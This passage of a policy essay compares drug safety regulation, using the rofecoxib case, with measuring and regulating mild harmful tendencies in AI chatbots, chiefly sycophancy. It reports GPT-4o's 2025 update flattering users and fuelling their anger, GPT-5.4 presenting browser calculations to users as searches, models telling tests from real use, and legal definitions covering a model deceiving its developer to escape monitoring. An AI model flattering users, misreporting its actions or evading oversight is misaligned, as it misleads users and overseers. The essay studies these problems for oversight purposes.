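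At VIGOR's relative risk of 5, the share of cases attributable to the drug is 80 per cent. It is 49 per cent at APPROVe's 1.96, and 30 per cent at the 1.43 found by pooling the placebo-controlled trials. Courts also consider other evidence, such as a patient's age and medical history, but some have treated a doubling of risk as the threshold for showing that a drug probably caused the injury. A drug that raised the risk by 43 per cent could cause tens of thousands of heart attacks, and its maker could still argue in nearly every case that the patient would probably have had one anyway.

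## Mild tendencies measured in widely used AI models

An AI model can affect many people without anyone being able to prove it in a single case, just as nobody could tell from one heart attack whether rofecoxib had caused it. The best-studied mild tendency is to agree with users or flatter them, which is called sycophancy. If someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a job and gets an encouraging answer, leaving may be a good idea, or the model may encourage almost everyone who seems to want to leave. One conversation isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

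### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally made GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and attributed the change to too much focus on short-term feedback. It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

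OpenAI trains its chat models partly by having them write replies, scoring the replies and making high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several signals, including correctness, safety and popularity with users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. As well as flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

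Before release, OpenAI ran the updated model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users who tried it in a live comparison also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but none of the release tests measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' unease and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

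The live comparison was a poor check on this fault because it measured users' approval of the model, which the new training signal had rewarded.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted five days, whereas four and a half years passed between the end of VIGOR and the withdrawal of rofecoxib.

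A company can replace a chatbot for all its users far more easily than it can recall a drug. But this sycophancy was strong enough to be noticed within days, and a milder change might not have been. The rollback also didn't remove sycophancy altogether, since OpenAI described the restored version only as more balanced. The company promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when users' ratings were good.

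### Signs of mental illness among ChatGPT's users

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how many users showed possible signs of a mental health crisis in a given week. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. OpenAI's DevDay 2026 recap put the number at 1.2 billion in September 2026. The last column of the table applies the 2025 rates to this later number. It is only an illustration, because both the models and the users have changed since 2025.

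| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | Users in October 2025 | Illustration for September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

OpenAI's figures don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many of the people counted would have been unwell without using a chatbot, and some probably turned to one because they were unwell. Measuring any excess due to ChatGPT would require the rate among comparable people who don't use it. If using ChatGPT raised the rate of psychosis or mania by 5 per cent, it would account for about 27,000 of the 560,000 people. The figures are also compatible with ChatGPT reducing the total by steering enough people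 towards treatment.

The counts also depend on how well an automated system recognises rare conversations. Suppose that 5 in every 10,000 users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the system flags four of them along with three of the other 9,995. The measured rate would be 0.07 per cent, and three of the seven flagged users would be false alarms, even though the system misjudged only 0.03 per cent of unaffected users. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change its estimates significantly.

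The quality of the model's replies is more informative about the model itself. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5, a successor to GPT-4o, reduced unsatisfactory replies in real use by 65 per cent in conversations about severe mental illness or suicide, and by about 80 per cent in those showing emotional reliance. It did not give the underlying rates, so these percentages don't show how many unsatisfactory replies remained.

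On a test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the share of satisfactory replies rose from 27 to 92 per cent. OpenAI had chosen conversations in which models were likely to fail, so the failure rate in ordinary use is far lower than the remaining 8 per cent. The ratings are also partly a matter of judgement, since clinicians who rated the same replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

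### Experiments on sycophantic replies

Randomised experiments can separate the effect of a model from the condition of the people who choose to use it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. The models did so 49 per cent more often than people did. They also sided with the writer in 51 per cent of 2,000 internet forum posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

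In the next experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. They were randomly assigned a version that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. The endorsing version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do. After eight exchanges, people who had used it rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale (confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26) than those who had used the disapproving version. They were also 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship (0.22 to 0.75), but they trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

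Like VIGOR, the experiment had no neutral comparison, so the disapproving chatbot may account for some of the difference. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that people often took replies meant to be neutral as approval. They also measured people's intentions immediately after the conversation, not whether anyone later apologised.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, and followed them for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. At the end, people in the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent no less time with other people.

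That difference is too small to notice in one person. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen member of the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than a randomly chosen member of the neutral group about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. The researchers listed satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so the result needs to be replicated. They also instructed the chatbot to affirm whatever people said, and an ordinary model would probably have a smaller effect.

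In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 participants to make ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning and then talked to an ordinary chatbot, to a deliberately more sycophantic version or to neither. The ordinary chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it.

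Despite this one-sidedness, the ordinary chatbot brought the choices of people leaning opposite ways closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. Their choices should have moved further apart if the chatbot had pushed people further in the direction they already favoured. The effect was much weaker with the more sycophantic version, but even that didn't leave people significantly further apart than no chat did. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann had asked for predictions, 82 per cent had expected the chatbot to drive people apart.

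Sycophancy made the advice less useful, but even slanted advice contained facts and objections that people hadn't considered. An ordinary chatbot can leave people better off than having no chatbot, but worse off than an otherwise identical one that flatters less.

The decisions in this experiment were mostly unemotional, so the result is only weak reassurance about family quarrels and none about delusions. There is contrary evidence even for abstract problems. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 participants tried to discover a hidden rule. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the paper as a sign that chatbots may strengthen people's habit of looking for confirmation of what they already believe.

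To see whether newer models are more sycophantic, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these were about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and there was no upward trend over time. Participants in the experiment found the more sycophantic version less useful and enjoyed it less. Ibrahim and colleagues had found the opposite, with 54.6 per cent of 500 people who tried three chatbots wanting to continue with the sycophantic one. People may want more affirmation when discussing their personal lives than when choosing investments. If so, commercial pressure towards sycophancy is strongest in personal conversations, where sycophancy could do the most damage.

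### Distorted beliefs in real conversations

Experiments on volunteers can measure a model's effects, but not how often those effects occur in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable model then rated how far the rest could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, it rated the risk to beliefs as severe if Claude had confirmed a delusion. The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written.

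The last column follows the researchers in assuming a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day.

| Finding | Share of conversations | Conversations a day |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs of distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs of distorted actions | 0.018% | 18,000 |
| Severely vulnerable user | About 0.3% | 300,000 |

Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by sycophantically validating what they already thought. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of all use. An average over all conversations is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone asking for marriage advice, much as an average over all rofecoxib users was a poor guide to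 the risk for those with heart disease.

With 1.5 million conversations, chance adds very little uncertainty to these rates, but rating errors could add much more. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95 per cent of test cases, but one level separates moderate from severe. If 1 per cent of conversations were moderate and the model wrongly rated one in twenty of them as severe, those errors alone would produce a severe rate of 0.05 per cent. But Sharma and colleagues think they also missed many actual distortions, because people who come to regret following advice seldom return to the chatbot to report it.

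The study had no comparison group either. Some of these users might have gotten the same confirmation from a friend or a website, so the daily totals are not counts of false beliefs that Claude caused.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, the share with at least a moderate potential for distortion appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to a change in the models, in the users, or in which users gave ratings. The conversations with this potential received more thumbs-up ratings than average. That supports OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o episode, because a company that trains on such ratings will reward some of the replies most likely to mislead people.

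### How many tests can rule out a rare behaviour

OpenAI missed the sycophancy in GPT-4o because it had no release test for it. A developer that does test for the right behaviour can still miss it if it is rare. If a behaviour occurs in a proportion *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at the 95 per cent level, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

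(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact version, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* recommends the approximation to drug-safety specialists as the "rule of 3". It is also the reasoning behind the ICH's minimum of 100 patients treated for a year. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, it gives these limits:

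| Tests with no event | Highest rate still plausible | Possible events a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |

Claude showed a severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076 per cent of conversations. About 4,000 conversations with no such case would be enough to rule out a rate that high. Detecting that a new model had a 30 per cent higher rate would take far more, about 264,000 conversations with each model by the formula for comparing two rates.

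These numbers assume that the tests resemble real use and that the developer recognises every event. If it recognises only half of them, the upper limit doubles to 6 ÷ n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly recommends asking, when a drug trial reports no harm, how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

### Forecasting from smaller tests

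A model can answer the same question harmlessly 999 times and give a dangerous answer the next time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each question would produce a bad answer, which gives more information than recording only whether it did. They then studied how the highest of these probabilities grew as they tried more questions.

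They found, in simplified form, that each tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies −log p for the most dangerous question by about the same factor, where *p* is the probability that the question produces a bad answer. Suppose the worst of 100 questions has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 1,000. In base 10, −log p has fallen from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Another tenfold increase should bring it to 2.25, and one more to 1.69. The worst of 100,000 questions should therefore produce a bad answer about 2 per cent of the time, although the developer has tested only 1,000 questions and may not have seen any bad answers.

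Jones and colleagues fitted this pattern to the ten most dangerous questions in each test set. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts this accurate can warn a developer of a problem, but they can't detect a 30 per cent increase in risk. The method also depends on the test questions being a fair sample of what users will ask.

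*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular question. The researchers alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers far more often, then weight each answer to correct for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, each such answer counts as one thousandth of an event. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. By the rule of 3, 500 samples from the original model with no harmful answers would only rule out rates above 0.6 per cent.

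*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would use extreme amounts of computing resources. The estimates varied substantially with the set of prompts as well as with the model, so a developer still has to know what people will ask to estimate these rates.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to solve that problem by testing new models on conversations that people have already had. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow such use and removed identifying details. They replaced the old model's last reply in each conversation with one written by the new model. Another model checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about using a tool. The researchers used the share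 of replies with each fault as a forecast, which they could compare with real use after release.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5 across several versions of GPT-5. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results. Overall, these forecasts were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, because many rates had barely changed. But among the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulating deployment gave the better forecast for eight. The method is therefore more useful than the overall result suggests, since a developer most needs a warning when a model's behaviour has changed.

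The largest forecasting error involved GPT-5.4 using its web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to technical differences between the simulation and the live system, which should be possible to fix.

Realistic conversations also make it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave differently. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones as tests, but it correctly identified nearly all the traditional tests.

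Newer models did not always do better. When OpenAI used GPT-5.5 to replay its employees' coding sessions, the model misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

Replay can't measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI. In a service with 100 million messages a day, a fault just below that threshold could appear almost 500 times daily. The sycophancy in GPT-4o was far more common, so replay would probably have exposed it if someone had thought to look for it. But replay measures only what a model writes, so researchers have to study people to find out how sycophantic replies affect them. Ibrahim and colleagues needed more than a thousand participants over three weeks to detect a difference of 0.19 points in satisfaction.

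## Which parts of drug regulation fit AI models

A developer can test what its model writes, and researchers can test how the replies affect volunteers. Drug regulators can also order studies, examine the data and have a product changed or removed. Some of these arrangements would work better for AI models than they did for rofecoxib, but others would be much harder to apply.

### Comparison groups and outcomes

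A company that runs a chatbot can randomly assign users to two versions and compare the results, which Merck could not do with the millions of people already taking rofecoxib. Random assignment avoids the confounding that affected the studies of health records, and with hundreds of millions of users, chance has little effect on the comparison.

But comparing two versions of a chatbot, like comparing rofecoxib with naproxen, doesn't show how either compares with using neither. If both versions raise the rate of some harm by 20 per cent compared with no chatbot, the relative risk between them is 1. A developer could withhold its product from a random group, but many of those people would use a rival's instead. Random comparisons are therefore a good way to check whether an update has made a model worse, but they work poorly for finding out whether chatbots in general do harm.

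Choosing an outcome to measure is harder still. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) points out that drug regulators test a drug against an agreed end point, whereas makers of general-purpose AI seldom make claims specific enough to test. In VIGOR, specialists could confirm a heart attack without knowing which drug the patient had taken. The harm from a chatbot that agrees too readily might be a broken engagement, a bad investment or a month of delusions, and such harm happens outside the chat, where the developer can't see it.

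In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for Google, want monitoring of health chatbots to eventually include users' actual health. They expect privacy rules and the separation of data between organisations to make this difficult. They also doubt that user complaints alone will be enough. They are very likely right when a chatbot's harmful tendency is mild, since someone it has wrongly reassured has no reason to complain.

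### Studies after release

Since 2007 the FDA has been able to order a company to study a drug already on sale. Neither California's nor New York's AI law gives a regulator that power over an AI model. Even if one did, most users would have moved to a newer version by the time a one-year study ended, because developers replace their models every few months.

The results could still be useful, because a model's successors often share its tendencies. Conlon and Schwardmann, for example, found newer models about as sycophantic as older ones. A study of one version therefore provides some evidence about the next, much as a trial of one COX-2 inhibitor provided some evidence about another. The inference is weaker for AI, because a change in training can make a tendency much worse within days, as happened with GPT-4o. An ongoing study of the whole service would suit AI better. After each update,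 the developer could keep a small random group of users on the previous version and follow both them and the users who were updated.

The FDA already faces this problem with medical devices that use generative AI. In August 2026 it asked for comments on how to test these devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. The testing would be loosely modeled on how doctors are trained and assessed, and the monitoring would be proportionate to a device's risk. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring later. That monitoring could include clinicians checking samples of a device's output and the manufacturer repeating its tests at intervals. Existing rules call for new checks when a manufacturer changes the design, but a generative model's performance can drift without a design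 change. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, the agency also asked about monitoring the foundation model, the general-purpose model on which a company builds its device.

Accepting more uncertainty before sale makes sense only if monitoring follows, and drug companies have often been late with the studies they owed the FDA. The record for medical AI is no better. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9 per cent of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after release.

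### Access to data

Outside researchers could study rofecoxib because insurers and health plans, not Merck, held the patient records. A chatbot's developer usually holds the only record of who used which version and what it told them. Outside researchers can test the model or recruit volunteers, but they can't check the developer's account of ordinary use. Independent access to records therefore matters even more for AI than it did for rofecoxib.

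Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, propose that governments collect data on the number of users, the sectors that use AI and the kinds of requests people make. They acknowledge that collecting this data would be difficult because people type private information into chatbots, usage figures can reveal business opportunities to competitors, and someone has to pay for the work.

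Sentinel's design would solve part of the privacy problem. Each developer could run the same program on its own computers and send back only counts, as insurers do. But this would not cover models that people download and run themselves, because no company keeps a central record of those conversations.

Voluntary sharing has been narrower. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, describes an agreement under which Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others share information about security flaws, unauthorised access to models and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The agreement does not cover slight effects on ordinary users. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the FDA is considering a voluntary programme in which developers of foundation models would give it confidential information to use when reviewing medical devices. This would help the FDA,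 but it would not let outsiders check the agency's conclusions the way Jüni and Ross did with rofecoxib.

### Numerical limits

The FDA could set margins of 1.8 and 1.3 for diabetes drugs because it had an agreed set of events and a control group. The European Union has no such figure for AI models. In its code of practice for general-purpose AI, it asks developers to adopt their own frameworks for keeping serious large-scale risks "acceptable". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that rapid technical change has prevented a stable scientific consensus on such risks.

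Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues oppose universal pass marks and want each application's pass mark to depend on its clinical risk. A tool that summarises a doctor's notes does need a different pass mark from one that advises people about chest pain. But if developers set their own, they can choose pass marks that their models already meet.

Dolin and colleagues propose a more exact rule for AI systems that predict or diagnose disease. The user chooses a tolerance, τ, for how much accuracy the system may lose after release, and the alarm goes off only when the data show that:

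accuracy before release − accuracy after release > τ

This resembles a non-inferiority margin, but it reverses the burden of proof. Suppose τ is 2 percentage points and accuracy falls from 90 to 87 per cent, measured on 200 patients before release and 200 after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from a gain of about 3 points to a loss of about 9. This result does not trigger an alarm, because the interval includes losses smaller than 2 points. A drug with the same result would fail a non-inferiority test, because the interval also includes losses larger than 2 points. A developer who collects little data is therefore more likely to avoid an alarm than to pass a non-inferiority test.

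Even this rule requires someone to find out whether each prediction was correct, which may take a long time or never happen. Dolin and colleagues exclude chatbots because monitoring is still unsolved even for simpler systems.

### Warnings and withdrawal

A drug label informs a doctor, who can then decide against prescribing the drug. The AI Now Institute notes that doctors and insurers provide a second safeguard when drug regulation fails, and that AI has few equivalents. A chatbot's warning goes straight to the user, who may not read it. However, an AI developer can often fix a fault instead of warning about it, whereas Merck could lower the dose of rofecoxib or restrict its use but could not change the molecule.

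Developers can also withdraw a model within days, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but this helps only if the replacement is safer. Suppose users of one chatbot have 1.3 times the background rate of some harm, and users of its main rival have 1.25 times. If everyone using the first switches to the rival, five sixths of the excess remains. Heart patients who moved from a COX-2 inhibitor to diclofenac had the same problem. Developers also can't recall copies of a model they have released for download.

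### Approval before release

The most ambitious proposal would require developers to get government approval before releasing a powerful model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that a new agency should license AI development above a certain scale. *Certified Safe* (2024) also recommends seriously considering an approval system and taking the preparatory steps in stages.

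The AI Now Institute neither endorses nor rejects a new agency, but it explains why requiring approval before sale gives a regulator so much power. A company can't sell a drug until it has produced evidence about it, so it pays for research that nobody would otherwise do. That evidence must cover benefits as well as risks, and AI policy has largely neglected benefits. The regulator has less leverage once the drug is on sale, as the long negotiation over rofecoxib's label showed.

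The institute also sees a serious difficulty with general-purpose models, because regulators can't list in advance every harm that such a model might do, although they can test an AI product with a definite use, such as reading scans. A 2026 Washington Examiner editorial, *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control*, argues that delays in FDA approval have held back promising medicines and that a similar rule would hold back AI.

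The main weakness of approval for mild tendencies is that it comes too early. The trials before rofecoxib's approval could not reveal its risk, and tests before release would show even less about how a chatbot affects people's lives. A staged release would show more. A developer with a billion users could give a new model to a random 1 per cent of them, or 10 million people, for a month. That would delay the full release by weeks, whereas a large drug trial takes years, so delay is a weaker objection than it is for drugs.

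The US government has moved away from formal approval. In July 2026 the outgoing White House AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruled out formal licensing, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Later that month, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration was considering an independent body with industry input, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. In August the government finished a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but it had not published the framework by mid-September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

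### Continuous monitoring

Other proposals are based on pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of drugs after they go on sale. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) calls it the closest model for tracking harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence or loss of skills. It proposes that outside evaluators combine automated simulations, expert attempts to provoke failures and monitoring after release, with separate attention to children, adolescents and older people.

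Fixed tests of a model's output before release can't detect harms that take months to develop, but researchers can also follow volunteers before a release, as Ibrahim and colleagues did for three weeks.

Pharmacovigilance also has a poor record with the kind of harm that rofecoxib caused. Spontaneous reports missed it, and incident reports would probably miss a mild tendency in an AI model for the same reason. Williams and Scurrell cite a count of documented AI incidents that rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. Nobody can tell whether AI became more or less dangerous per user without knowing how much people used it each year. Active surveillance would be more useful, but it requires the developer's records and information about people's lives, a combination that worries privacy advocates.

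### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. The code is optional, but its signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model before release (ALLAI, 2025). Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). These powers are broader in some respects than the FDA's powers over rofecoxib were.

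The Act's separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose staff, require monitoring after sale. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these rules, and AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* lists 2 December 2027 as the new date for many of them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the state. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to METR, a group that evaluates AI models, a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

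New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 and approved amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments, set out in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. They keep incident reports confidential, but the state must publish anonymised summaries each year from 2028.

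| Law | What developers must report | Normal deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, under the code | Serious harm to a person's health, to infrastructure, to fundamental rights, to property or to the environment | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days |
| RAISE Act | A critical safety incident, with the same definition | 72 hours |

Both state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

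### Whether these definitions would catch a mild tendency

California and New York recognise four kinds of critical safety incident. The definitions that Counsel Stack reproduces from the California law are:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
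- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from "a single incident". The harm counts only if the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

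Suppose sycophantic advice seriously injures 10,000 people a week, each in a separate conversation. That is 200 times the law's threshold of 50, but the injuries are hard to describe as a single incident. A lawyer might argue that releasing the faulty update was the incident, but the argument would still fail because flattering users is not on the law's list of dangerous conduct. An equivalent law for drugs would not have required Merck to report the VIGOR trial.

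Even dramatic events may not meet the threshold. Illinois has passed a law with the same definition, and the Institute for Law & AI found it "far from clear" that any of the three laws required disclosure of a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Congress moves at tech pace* discusses a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, in which three of the four triggers would require no harm. But the triggers are events such as stolen weights, deception of the developer and loss of control, so the bill would not cover mild sycophancy either.

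The European definition comes closer, because serious harm to one person is enough. But the developer must have reason to suspect that its model was involved. If a chatbot raises the rate of psychosis by 30 per cent, it causes 30 of every 130 cases among its users. The developer could report all 130, most of which would have happened anyway, or report none because no single case seems suspicious enough. Less serious effects, such as a slight fall in people's satisfaction with their friends, would not count no matter how many people they affected.

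act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* reports that the Commission also considers it essential for developers to track possible warning signs continuously, before any serious incident occurs. This could bring a tendency to light if developers compare rates as well as collecting individual cases. A reporting duty designed for mild tendencies would apply when a comparison showed that a model had raised the rate of a named harm by more than a set amount, even if nobody could identify the people it had harmed.

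### One tendency at two scales

Suppose a chatbot has a tendency that seriously harms 1 in 100,000 of its weekly users each week. Its good advice prevents comparable harm to another 3 in 100,000, so on balance it is worth using. The background rate of the harm is 5 per 100,000 a week. A version without the tendency would keep the benefits.

To find the harm in a randomised comparison of the two versions, the formula used earlier for rofecoxib requires:

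7.84 × (0.00005 + 0.00006) ÷ 0.00001² = 8.6 million user-weeks in each group

Assume that 1 per cent of users agree to let researchers follow what happens to them outside the chat, and that half of them get each version.

| | 1 million weekly users | 1 billion weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| Cases caused in a week | 10 | 10,000 |
| Cases caused in a year | 520 | 520,000 |
| Cases caused by each day of delay | 1.4 | 1,400 |
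| Participants in the comparison | 10,000 | 10 million |
| Time needed to detect the harm | 33 years | 12 days |
| One user's risk of harm in a week | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Harms prevented for each one caused | 3 | 3 |

The smaller service has no practical way to detect this tendency on its own. The larger one would soon have enough participants, though it would still have to wait for any harm that takes months to develop. Its main difficulty would be measuring the outcome in 10 million people.

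A test is also worth far more at the larger service. If a $5 million test lets the developer remove the tendency a year sooner, each case avoided costs about $9,600 at the smaller service and $10 at the larger. If only one test in ten finds anything, the costs rise to $96,000 and $96, and the developer still has a strong reason to run the test at the larger service.

Speed matters for the same reason. A five-day delay in fixing the fault leads to 7 harms at the smaller service and about 7,100 at the larger. But the wrong response also does more damage at a larger service. If the larger service shut down for a week and people had no substitute, it would avoid 10,000 harms but fail to prevent 30,000 others. Restoring an earlier version without the fault would avoid the harms and keep the benefits.

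As with a drug, none of this changes the balance for one user.

### Whether widely used models should face a stricter limit

The best argument for a stricter limit is that developers can often make a model safer without withdrawing it. Suppose that halving the tendency costs $10 million in extra training and testing. Over a year, that is about $38,000 per case avoided at the smaller service and $38 at the larger one, so it is reasonable to expect the larger service to reach a lower risk. The argument was much weaker for rofecoxib, because meeting a stricter limit would mainly have meant restricting or withdrawing the drug.

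Weighing benefits against risks for users may also leave out harm to other people. The AI Now Institute distinguishes between people who use an AI system and people it is used on. A chatbot that encourages someone to end a marriage affects the spouse too. And if a billion people receive advice with the same slant, their mistakes may reinforce one another in an election or a financial market. An estimate that treats each user separately would miss that effect.

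But a fixed cap on the total harm from each service would have perverse results. Under a limit of 1,000 cases a week, the service with a billion users would have to reduce its risk to 1 in a million. A thousand services with a million users each could keep the original risk of 1 in 100,000, because each would cause only 10 cases. Together they would still cause 10,000, and none of them could detect the problem alone. If the cap drove people from the large service to smaller ones, the total could rise.

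A limit that counted only harm might also encourage developers to make their models refuse difficult conversations. In the example, a chatbot that turned away everyone in distress might cause fewer cases but also prevent far fewer. Regulators would therefore also need to measure benefits, which are at least as hard to observe outside the chat as harms are.

Asking for more evidence from widely used services is easier to justify than setting a lower permitted risk for each user. The EU's Digital Services Act is a precedent, since it places its strictest duties on online platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. These platforms must assess their risks and pay for independent audits, but they don't have to meet a lower rate of harm per user. Stein and colleagues cite the Act's threshold in support of collecting user numbers for AI.

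The American state laws use other measures of size. New York's legislature wrote that developers should take care in proportion to "the scale of the foreseeable risks", but its law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places extra duties on companies with high revenue. It does not cover a model trained with less computing power, however many people use it.
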